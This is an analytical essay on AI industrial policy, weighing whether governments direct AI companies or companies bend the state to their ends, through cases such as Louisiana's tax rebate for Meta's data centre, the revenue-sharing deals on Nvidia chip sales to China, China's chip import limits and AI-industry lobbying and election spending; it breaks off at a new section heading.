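# Does the state use AI, or does AI use the state? Industrial policy, cheap access and the control of advanced AI

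## What industrial policy is and what it means to control AI

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has. Governments carry it out through subsidies, purchases, trade rules, investment and ownership. Many now aim it at artificial intelligence (AI), especially advanced AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. AI developers, the companies and institutes that train such models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek), also want things from governments, such as electricity, land, contracts and tax relief. This raises the question of who is directing whom. States may be using AI and the companies behind it to get growth, jobs and military strength, or the companies may be using the state, with the public goals mostly a pretext.

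A data centre in Louisiana fits both descriptions. Early in 2024 Meta, an AI developer, told the Louisiana side that it liked a state-owned site in Richland Parish. It also said the project could not go ahead unless Meta could avoid sales tax on its servers and equipment, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025). Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas already offered such incentives. Louisiana did not, and its legislators could not take up tax bills in the session about to begin. They still passed the measure in that session, as a rebate on state and local sales and use taxes (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 730 (HB 827)*, 2024). Meta took the site with a $10 billion plan. By 13 July 2026 the figure had reached $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center*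 (2026).

Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that courts investors, presents this as the state getting what it wanted, an edge over other states and AI put to work "for the benefit of our economy and workforce". The agency's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* adds that Meta pays tens of millions of dollars in taxes every year, and that sales tax from construction has paid for record supplements to school staff in the parish. The deal can also be described as Meta setting its terms and the legislature meeting them. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.3 billion for the tax break, which an analyst at Good Jobs First, a group that tracks public subsidies, thought was conservative.

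How much revenue Louisiana gave up depends on what Meta would have done without the rebate. Fernandes and Reed (2026) point out in *Industrial Policy for Development*, a World Bank report, that any figure for forgone tax is an upper bound, because it assumes that the investment would have happened anyway. If Meta would have gone elsewhere, Louisiana gave up no revenue. Meta's threat to do so was at least credible, since four other southern states had incentives waiting. But Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counts 36 of the 50 states with tax incentives for data centres. When most states offer them, much of their effect for the country as a whole is probably to determine where a data centre is built rather than whether it is built.

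### Two definitions and five instruments

Economists disagree on whether a measure has to serve the public to count as industrial policy. Fernandes and Reed define industrial policy as "a government action expected to increase a strategic business activity", where "strategic" means only that a government has decided one activity matters more than others. Act 730 meets this definition regardless of who gains from it. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policy as policies that explicitly target a change in the structure of the economy "in pursuit of some public goal", such as innovation, good jobs or help for a lagging region. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, also includes public goals in her definition, in a conversation that the AI Now Institute published. In the same conversation, she describes the American policy of recent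 decades as industrial policy designed to hand power to the private sector, which does not quite fit that definition unless a professed public goal is enough.

The definition of industrial policy affects which policies are counted. The Global Trade Alert, a database of state interventions that affect trade, recorded nearly 30,000 policy announcements between 2017 and 2022. Fernandes and Reed report that a group including Juhász and Lane used software to find those in which governments declared an intent to change the make-up of the economy, and accepted only about 9,000. The software left out an Indian subsidy scheme for large-scale electronics manufacturing, which most people would call industrial policy.

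A government's intent is also hard to infer from results. Juhász and colleagues show that simple correlations between support and industrial growth cannot distinguish a government that is developing its economy from one that is paying off well-connected firms, since both can produce the same data. Louisiana is an example of this problem. Outsiders can, however, check the conditions attached to support. Juhász and colleagues note that a government with a public goal will usually ask for something in return, such as a set number of jobs. Some data-centre deals look weak on that test. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centres, which together guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per centre. Roughly half of the agreements had no job terms. The guarantees are minimums, so actual employment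 may be higher, and a county may care more about its future tax base than about jobs, but a local government that wanted jobs and left them out of the contract bargained weakly.

The neutral definition of industrial policy is safer for studying who directs whom. If a measure must serve a public goal to count as industrial policy, any suspicion that companies have bent it to their own ends becomes a dispute over whether the term applies. Economists call the suspected problem regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it is supposed to direct or oversee.

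The instruments fall roughly into five groups. Subsidies include cash grants and tax relief like Louisiana's. Procurement is buying by the state, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, observes that it can create a first market for a new product. Trade controls cover import tariffs, export licences and export bans. Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that China has required licences to export two metals, gallium and germanium, since 2023 and banned their sale to American buyers a year later. Public investment means the state pays for the facility. The French government, for example, has allocated more than a billion euros to public supercomputers. Ownership ranges from a fully state-owned enterprise to an equity stake, which is part-ownership of a company through its shares, with or without votes.

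Definitions of industrial policy vary in scope. Fernandes and Reed count 15 tools, from industrial parks to currency devaluation, and classify share purchases by state-owned banks as subsidies. In a 2024 collection of essays, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also includes competition law and other regulation. It observes that governments promoting AI often regulate it lightly for the same purpose. On that view, leaving an industry alone can also be industrial policy, and it costs the government unusually little.

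### The AI supply chain

These instruments act on different layers of the AI supply chain. At the bottom are minerals, and China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Next are chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for finished AI chips. Those chips need electricity, which has become a bottleneck in the United States, where a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Developers are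 the next layer, and applications are at the top, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT. By Akimitsu's measure, the chain is narrowest well below the models that get most of the public attention. A company or country that holds an input nobody else can supply has power over everything made from it, even if it has never trained a model.

### What it means to control AI

Control over an AI system here means the power to decide what it is for, who may use it, on what terms, and when it stops. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most writing on AI for not explaining what being in control means in general. It says a party has control when it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them, provided the goals were not certain to be met anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, and a lottery winner did not control the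 draw. Likewise, if Meta would have come to Louisiana anyway, the state did not control that outcome, even if its officials were pleased with it.

Chin and colleagues divide control into four requirements. The controlling party must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. Its parts must also not have conflicting aims. A ministry that has the legal power to shut down a model but no staff who can tell what the model is doing fails at the sensing stage, so it has little real control.

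Control in this sense depends on the party and the level being considered. Louisiana can get the data centre it wants and Meta the tax rebate it wants, while a resident of the parish who wanted neither may have lost some say over the place where they live. Several parties can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their work properly, even though no AI system has taken over the court. They allow that an AI system could be a party with goals of its own if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious.

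This definition is so broad that Meta and Louisiana could both have been in control, and we cannot determine from it alone which had more control. Asking who controls particular decisions helps, and for AI four decisions matter most.

Control over what is built lies first with the developer's managers, within the limits of the compute and money they can get. A government can influence their choices by funding or buying one kind of system and not another. Adding more participants alone may change little. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, writing in the AI Now Institute's collection, doubt that a wider range of builders would threaten the dominant companies while those companies still set the direction of research.

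Control over who may use a model depends heavily on how the developer releases it. Most developers keep their strongest models on servers they own or rent and give customers access through an account. In a restricted release, the developer admits only users that it or a government has approved. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

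Yet another party can control who profits. A chip maker or cloud company earns money whichever developer wins, and often also when a government builds its own computing centre. The AI Now Institute uses the term "de-risking state" for a government that creates a lucrative market for private firms while carrying most of the risk itself.

The last kind of control is the power to stop a system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its servers, a cloud company can cut off the developer, and a government may be able to order either of them to act. But there may be no way to switch off an open-weight model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Within about a week somebody leaked them, and they spread over a public file-sharing network. Meta could then no longer decide who used LLaMA or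 withdraw it, though it could still decide what to build next.

### Access, control and "democratising AI"

Access is permission to use a model on terms that its owner sets and can change. Someone who pays about $20 a month for a chatbot has access. If the developer tightens the usage limit or withdraws the model, the subscriber can complain or leave, but cannot overrule the decision. A person running an open-weight model has more than access, since nobody else can change or remove that copy, but they still have no say over what the next model will be.

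Talk of "democratising AI" tends to blur this difference. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, found AI companies using the phrase in four senses. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, which is how Stability AI promoted its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Democratising development means letting more people help to design and build AI. Over a year, for example, more than 1,000 volunteers used French government money to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing them widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output. Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over all these decisions, for example through legislation, public hearings or assemblies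 of citizens picked by lot.

Governance and development can conflict. AI tools for drug discovery are useful mainly to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, and a malicious user could use them to find new toxins. Suppose a citizens' assembly votes to restrict such a tool to licensed laboratories. The vote gives the public more say over AI, but it leaves outside programmers less able to study, modify or build on the model.

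Seger and colleagues would side with the assembly. In their view, wide use, wide development and shared profits have democratic value only if the people affected want them. This seems right, but it depends on having a process that is actually democratic. They concede that open consultations attract volunteers who may not represent anyone else, and that national institutions can settle matters only within their own borders, while a popular model has users in most countries. Someone who distrusts existing governments might reasonably prefer broad access now to a vote that may never happen.

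Disagreements about whether the state uses AI or AI uses the state are mostly about four questions. The first is what a subscription buys, and in particular whether cheap access gives users any power that lasts when the terms change. The second is how concentrated the supply chain is, and whether industrial policy can make it less concentrated or only redistributes money. The third is whether a government can overrule an AI company when the two want different things. The fourth is whether the public gains any control when the state owns part or all of such a company.

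## The view that governments use AI for their own economic and strategic ends

People who hold this view accept that AI companies benefit from public support. They argue that governments give it for their own ends, such as growth, military strength or independence from a rival, and that when a government and a company want different things, the government usually prevails. The United States is the hardest case for this view because its AI companies are the richest in the world and its president has made a point of removing rules they dislike.

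### The United States

Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, argues that much of what the Trump administration is doing goes beyond deregulation. The administration wants "unchallenged global technological dominance", and Chen describes three ways it is organising the AI industry to achieve this. It takes on part of the risk of building data centres and power plants, opens foreign markets to American AI, and buys shares in suppliers such as the chip maker Intel.

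Technology companies had private money for data centres but could not quickly get land, permits and electricity. Chen puts the 2025 spending of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at about $342 billion. The federal government could help with all three of the things they lacked. In 2025 Trump signed orders on data centres, coal and nuclear power that encouraged agencies to excuse more projects from environmental review. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres. In the data-centre order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce.

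By January 2026 the White House had not given details of this help. The industry was already receiving more money indirectly. An exemption from import tariffs for computer equipment cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025, and a tax law passed that year lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying assets at once. Chen complains that the public carries the risk of these investments without sharing in the rewards.

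The US government had a strong motive of its own. Chen cites an estimate that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That fits the view that the state is using the industry. But it also gives the companies some leverage, even if they never mention it, because a president who obstructs the industry puts economic growth at risk.

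The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, and Trump signed orders the same day that put several of them into effect. One order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write this requirement into contracts. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has to accept a condition on the product itself.

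In the Genesis Mission, the state also sets research goals. Trump's order of November 2025 told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform for science, and to choose national problems for it to work on in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials. The department says it wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 it announced more than $320 million in funding and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The department has scientific data and laboratories that the companies cannot easily get elsewhere, so it can bargain more effectively here than when it leases out land. But the funding is small, about a thousandth of what the five big companies spent that year.

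The US government's main instrument abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, from chips to finished applications, and the Commerce Department selects some of them. Other agencies can then provide loans, guarantees, equity or insurance against political risk. The stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Dean Ball, the main author of the Action Plan, has described the program more simply as a way to get AI data centres built in other countries.

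By July 2026 the programme had drawn 78 applications from companies, three times what officials had expected, and officials were warning of staff shortages, according to NewKerala's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 packages and said companies could apply for help with particular deals from 30 November (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). The selected groups get priority when officials review their exports, as Stan reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Any further federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), so selection has so far guaranteed companies little beyond a faster review.

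The programme may not change what companies do. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to treat it as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The same doubt applies to Louisiana's rebate for Meta. The order lets officials make exports depend on whether the buying country has "pro-innovation" rules, but this puts pressure on foreign governments, and American companies would presumably welcome it.

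### Taking a share of chip sales to China

Chip exports are a better test, because Nvidia badly wanted to sell to China and needed a licence. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip, to Chinese customers. It reversed course after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Late in 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 per cent, that Huang had offered 15, and that Trump then decided on 25 (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same share on its newer Blackwell chips.

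The payment needed a legal form because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's top lawyer had warned the company that handing over a share of its proceeds lacked a legal basis, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), a newsletter article that relies on an account by Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat. The administration turned to an import duty. On 14 January 2026, Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for use there (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). A separate rule that month required independent testing in the United States before a chip could go to China (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the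 United States for the test, which triggers the duty.

The administration also requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers, bars them from using the chips for military purposes, and limits China's imports to half the number of chips sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show how officials applied these terms. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), they approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies wanted to send, or about a quarter. That share suggests the government was holding companies back, but the approved buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the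 Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon added some buyers only after their licences had been approved, and being on the list does not prove that the army will use a particular chip. Still, officials who approve sales to such companies are relying heavily on the buyers' promises.

Whether the US government directed Nvidia depends on which of the government's goals counts. If it wanted revenue and some continued Chinese reliance on American chips, it directed Nvidia by setting a price that the company agreed to pay. But export controls were meant to deny China the computing power for advanced AI and military uses, and by that standard the government sold exceptions to its own policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the first deal on these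 grounds, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

The revenue was also slow to arrive, in large part because of the Chinese government. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

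### China

Chinese authorities approve imports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips case by case. By August 2026 the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report that Moon relays in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, the two companies had sought them, and Washington had agreed, but Beijing kept most of them out of the country. This is an unusually clear case of a state overruling AI companies on an ordinary business decision. Beijing aims to build up China's own chip industry, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market.

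Chinese officials use subsidies for the same purpose. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones. The Financial Times reported in the same month that some provinces were cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. These chips use more electricity for the same work, so the subsidy covers part of companies' cost of doing what the state wants. Few of the Texas tax agreements include a comparable condition.

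The national plans are much broader. In its "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues AI Plus. The Communist Party's proposals for that plan also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

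The money comes from several levels of government. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. Cities subsidise compute directly. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for companies to rent it. Developers accept political conditions as well as industrial ones. Since 2023 they have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, pass a security assessment and ensure that output reflects "core socialist values".

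The results are mixed. The AI Plus targets are not yet due, and adoption was already growing fast before the guideline could have had much effect. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Local governments have wasted money. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's new computing capacity was idle. Chinese chip makers have gained most visibly, though partly because American export controls kept out their strongest competitor.

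China's best-known AI success also owed little to state planning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best while running on less advanced chips, according to CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025). High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, provided the money. Within weeks of R1's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. There is therefore much stronger evidence that Beijing can restrict AI companies than that it can create good ones.

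### Countries that buy advanced AI

Unlike the American and Chinese governments, most governments have no leading AI developer or chip maker to direct. Many instead talk about "sovereign AI", which usually means running AI on computers inside the country and under its own laws. Chen observes that most countries lack the compute and engineers to copy the large American companies, but that many have land, and also energy, which the ageing American grid cannot supply quickly. These countries can use their land and energy to bargain.

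The European Union wants companies and researchers to be able to train very large models in Europe. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private consortia are to build them with some public money, and the EU is to get computing time in proportion to what it pays. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. A data centre in Europe would bring jobs, access to computing power and more protection against a foreign cloud company cutting off service, but Europe would still depend on American chips. Europe has an advantage in ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. However, the Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports, largely at Washington's urging, so this advantage has served American aims at least as much as European ones.

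India spends less and aims lower in the supply chain. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) and the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The government subsidises the rental of chips from private Indian providers, which had offered more than 38,000 by 2025, and does not own most of the computers itself. It lent the start-up Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips to train a model from scratch, on the understanding that Sarvam would build and run it in India. If the model is good enough, India will have one that supports Indian languages well and that no foreign developer can withdraw. However, the chips for the next model will probably also come from Nvidia or another foreign supplier.

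The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in trading energy and money for access to AI. It wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. They announced the project less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the UAE and Saudi Arabia access to leading American chips. Washington set conditions on the UAE's access. The UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and when the Commerce Department approved chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. The UAE also has some influence as an investor, since MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is a partner in OpenAI's American data-centre venture.

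All three buyers have benefited, but they have gained mostly access rather than control. Chen expects the American exports programme to make this worse, because a government that buys the full stack has less freedom to pick the parts that suit it. The terms of access can also change. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules for selling AI chips to third-party data centres abroad and added licence requirements for five more countries, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). CIGI's paper recommends that governments fund domestic research and skills to reduce their reliance on the large companies' infrastructure. That seems sensible, but it takes years and does nothing about the chip shortage in the meantime.

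### Do governments set conditions and enforce them?

A state directs companies when it asks them to do something they would not otherwise do and checks that they do it. The American record is weak by this standard, and not only under Trump. The AI Now Institute argued in 2024 that the Biden administration talked about an industrial policy for workers and small businesses but had no clear idea what public good its AI spending was for. In its plan to give researchers public compute, for example, the administration acknowledged that a few companies dominated the compute market but proposed nothing to change that.

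The Biden administration attached social conditions to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Companies that wanted large grants had to plan for their workers' child care. The Trump administration rejected "extraneous policy requirements" of this kind in its Action Plan, and took no board seats when it bought its stake in Intel. Critics want companies to do far more in return for public money. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that they pay a living wage and cover at least half of each worker's health insurance premium.

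Defenders of the administration can reply that these conditions have little to do with its goal of getting chip factories and data centres built quickly. On this view, every added requirement slows construction, and dropping the child care requirement is a choice about priorities rather than a surrender to companies. Chen dislikes the goal but grants that the policy has its own logic if one accepts it. Agencies must now require ideological neutrality in federal contracts for language models, however, so the administration objects only to conditions that other people want.

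That reply is weaker for conditions that serve the administration's own goals, such as export controls. On 3 December 2026 senators of both parties questioned Huang about smuggled Nvidia chips and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why "our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, which faces accusations of smuggling chips to China. *Jensen Huang Has No One to Blame But Himself* (Shultz, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the investigation halted after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. The timing does not prove that this contact caused the halt, but if it did, Nvidia had more influence over the enforcement of export controls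 than the officials responsible for it.

Another defence is that governments can get their way without written conditions. Chen allows that officials might sway a company by threatening to sell the state's shares in it, and Huang's readiness to pay 25 per cent on Blackwell chips suggests that Nvidia takes the president's wishes seriously. Companies probably do give way to unwritten pressure fairly often. But outsiders cannot check an unwritten condition, and a president who bargains in private can give up a public goal as easily as enforce one. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift", which suggests that he saw it as a benefit to Nvidia rather than a restriction.

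China passes the test more clearly, at least on chips, since its companies bear a cost they would rather avoid. In the United States, the same loans, land and tax relief can be read in opposite ways, and the amount of support doesn't show which reading is right. Chen sees a powerful state pursuing bad goals, while the Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes "a corporate takeover of state capacity".

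## The view that AI companies use industrial policy for theirs

AI companies asked for much of the help that governments now give them. Critics of the industry see this as a sign that the companies are in charge. They argue that the companies have enough money, expertise and economic importance to get public support on their own terms, and that officials who cite growth or national security are mostly repeating the industry's arguments.

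The economist Luigi Zingales described the general mechanism in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). A company with market power makes larger profits than it would under competition, so it has more money to spend on politics and more reason to spend it, because a government could tax those profits or open the market to rivals. If the spending works, the company gets rules that protect its position, and the resulting profits can pay for more political influence. Zingales called this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. Showing that it exists in AI would require evidence that companies' resources change policy and that the changed policy protects their market power. There is more evidence for the first step than for the second.

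### The race with China

AI companies have argued for years, sometimes from inside government, that the United States must help them to stay ahead of China, and that regulating them puts that lead at risk. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, according to *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), by the British think tank Common Wealth. It also said that even large technology companies could not match China's resources, so the state should pay for much of the research. Common Wealth objects that this leaves the public with the risk and gives the companies most of the gains.

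OpenAI has cited competition with China when asking the US government for specific measures. In March 2025 it told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America's AI industry. That October its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House about an "electron gap" (Lehane 2025). China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. Lehane recommended a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

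The AI Now Institute argues that the "arms race" has become a brand for industrial policy that boosts the industry and keeps regulators away. The arms race argument is convenient for the industry because it can be used to justify much the same support whether America is ahead or behind. It also has some basis, since China is adding power stations much faster than America and its government wants to lead in AI. The argument can also hurt companies. It is the main justification for the export controls that, by one estimate in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales. Common Wealth observes that the largest companies have lately softened their warnings about China because they want to do business there.

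### Requests for data centres and power

In a letter of October 2025, Lehane set out in detail what an AI developer wants from the state. He asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the federal tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, electrical equipment and AI data centres. He also requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of scarce parts, and a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials. He wanted faster environmental reviews, with exemptions for some construction on federal land, and quicker grid connections for data centres that can cut their power use when supplies are tight.

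OpenAI would have gained directly from most of this, since it was planning to build ten gigawatts of data centres at a cost of $500 billion. Lehane also argued that the public would benefit, citing an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to American economic output over three years. Officials should treat this estimate with some caution because it comes from the company asking for the money.

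The letter lets the government reuse its contents "without attribution". This wording is standard for such submissions and is not an attempt to hide anything, but it means that a company's proposal can become federal policy without any record of where it came from. A later policy that resembles the letter may also owe nothing to it, because Lehane praised several steps the administration had already taken, such as its work on grid connections.

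### Lobbying, election money and changes of job

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Eight large technology companies spent $71 million on lobbying on all subjects that year, according to figures from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, cited in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta spent the most, at $26 million. Nvidia spent almost $5 million, nearly eight times as much as the year before, and OpenAI spent just under $3 million.

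The developers' spending on lobbying kept rising in 2026. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) put their second-quarter spending at $1.97 million and $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

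These are small sums for the companies. Meta's lobbying bill for 2025 is about 0.05 per cent of what it plans to spend on its Louisiana site. If lobbying changes policy even slightly, it is a very good investment. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* points out that recent policy has matched the interests of the biggest spenders. Nvidia, for example, raised its lobbying budget and later got permission to sell better chips to China. But Jensen Huang also bargained with Trump in person, and lobbying totals are a poor measure of that kind of access.

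The industry also spends heavily on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections,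 while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on AI safety and transparency. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then shifted its spending mostly to safe seats. The most it spent on a close race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

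But money can influence politicians without winning elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, the model for the AI networks, get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. A senator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide to leave AI alone. White thinks the November losses have weakened this fear.

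People also move between companies and government. Lehane worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and Michael Kratsios, the Trump official who received the October letter, had been an executive at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. OpenAI has hired former Trump advisers, one of them to lead its global energy policy. The Climate and Community Institute complains of a revolving door that lets AI investors shape federal policy from within. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most such people have worked in the industry. But an official who expects to return to the industry has a reason to avoid offending future employers, even if no company asks for a favour.

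### Growth that depends on AI

American share prices and economic growth have come to depend on AI. The Climate and Community Institute cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan that four large cloud companies and their chip suppliers rose in value from $3 trillion to $18 trillion in a few years. If those shares fell sharply, many Americans would lose retirement savings, and an election would soon follow. A president might therefore protect the industry, which the institute says has come to seem "too strategic to fail", even without lobbying.

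This may be the industry's most important source of influence, and it is the hardest to detect, because it deters officials from proposing some policies in the first place. But one company cannot easily threaten to stop building data centres, since its rivals would take its customers. It can threaten to build somewhere else, as Meta did in Louisiana, but this works much better against a state government than against the federal government.

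### OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

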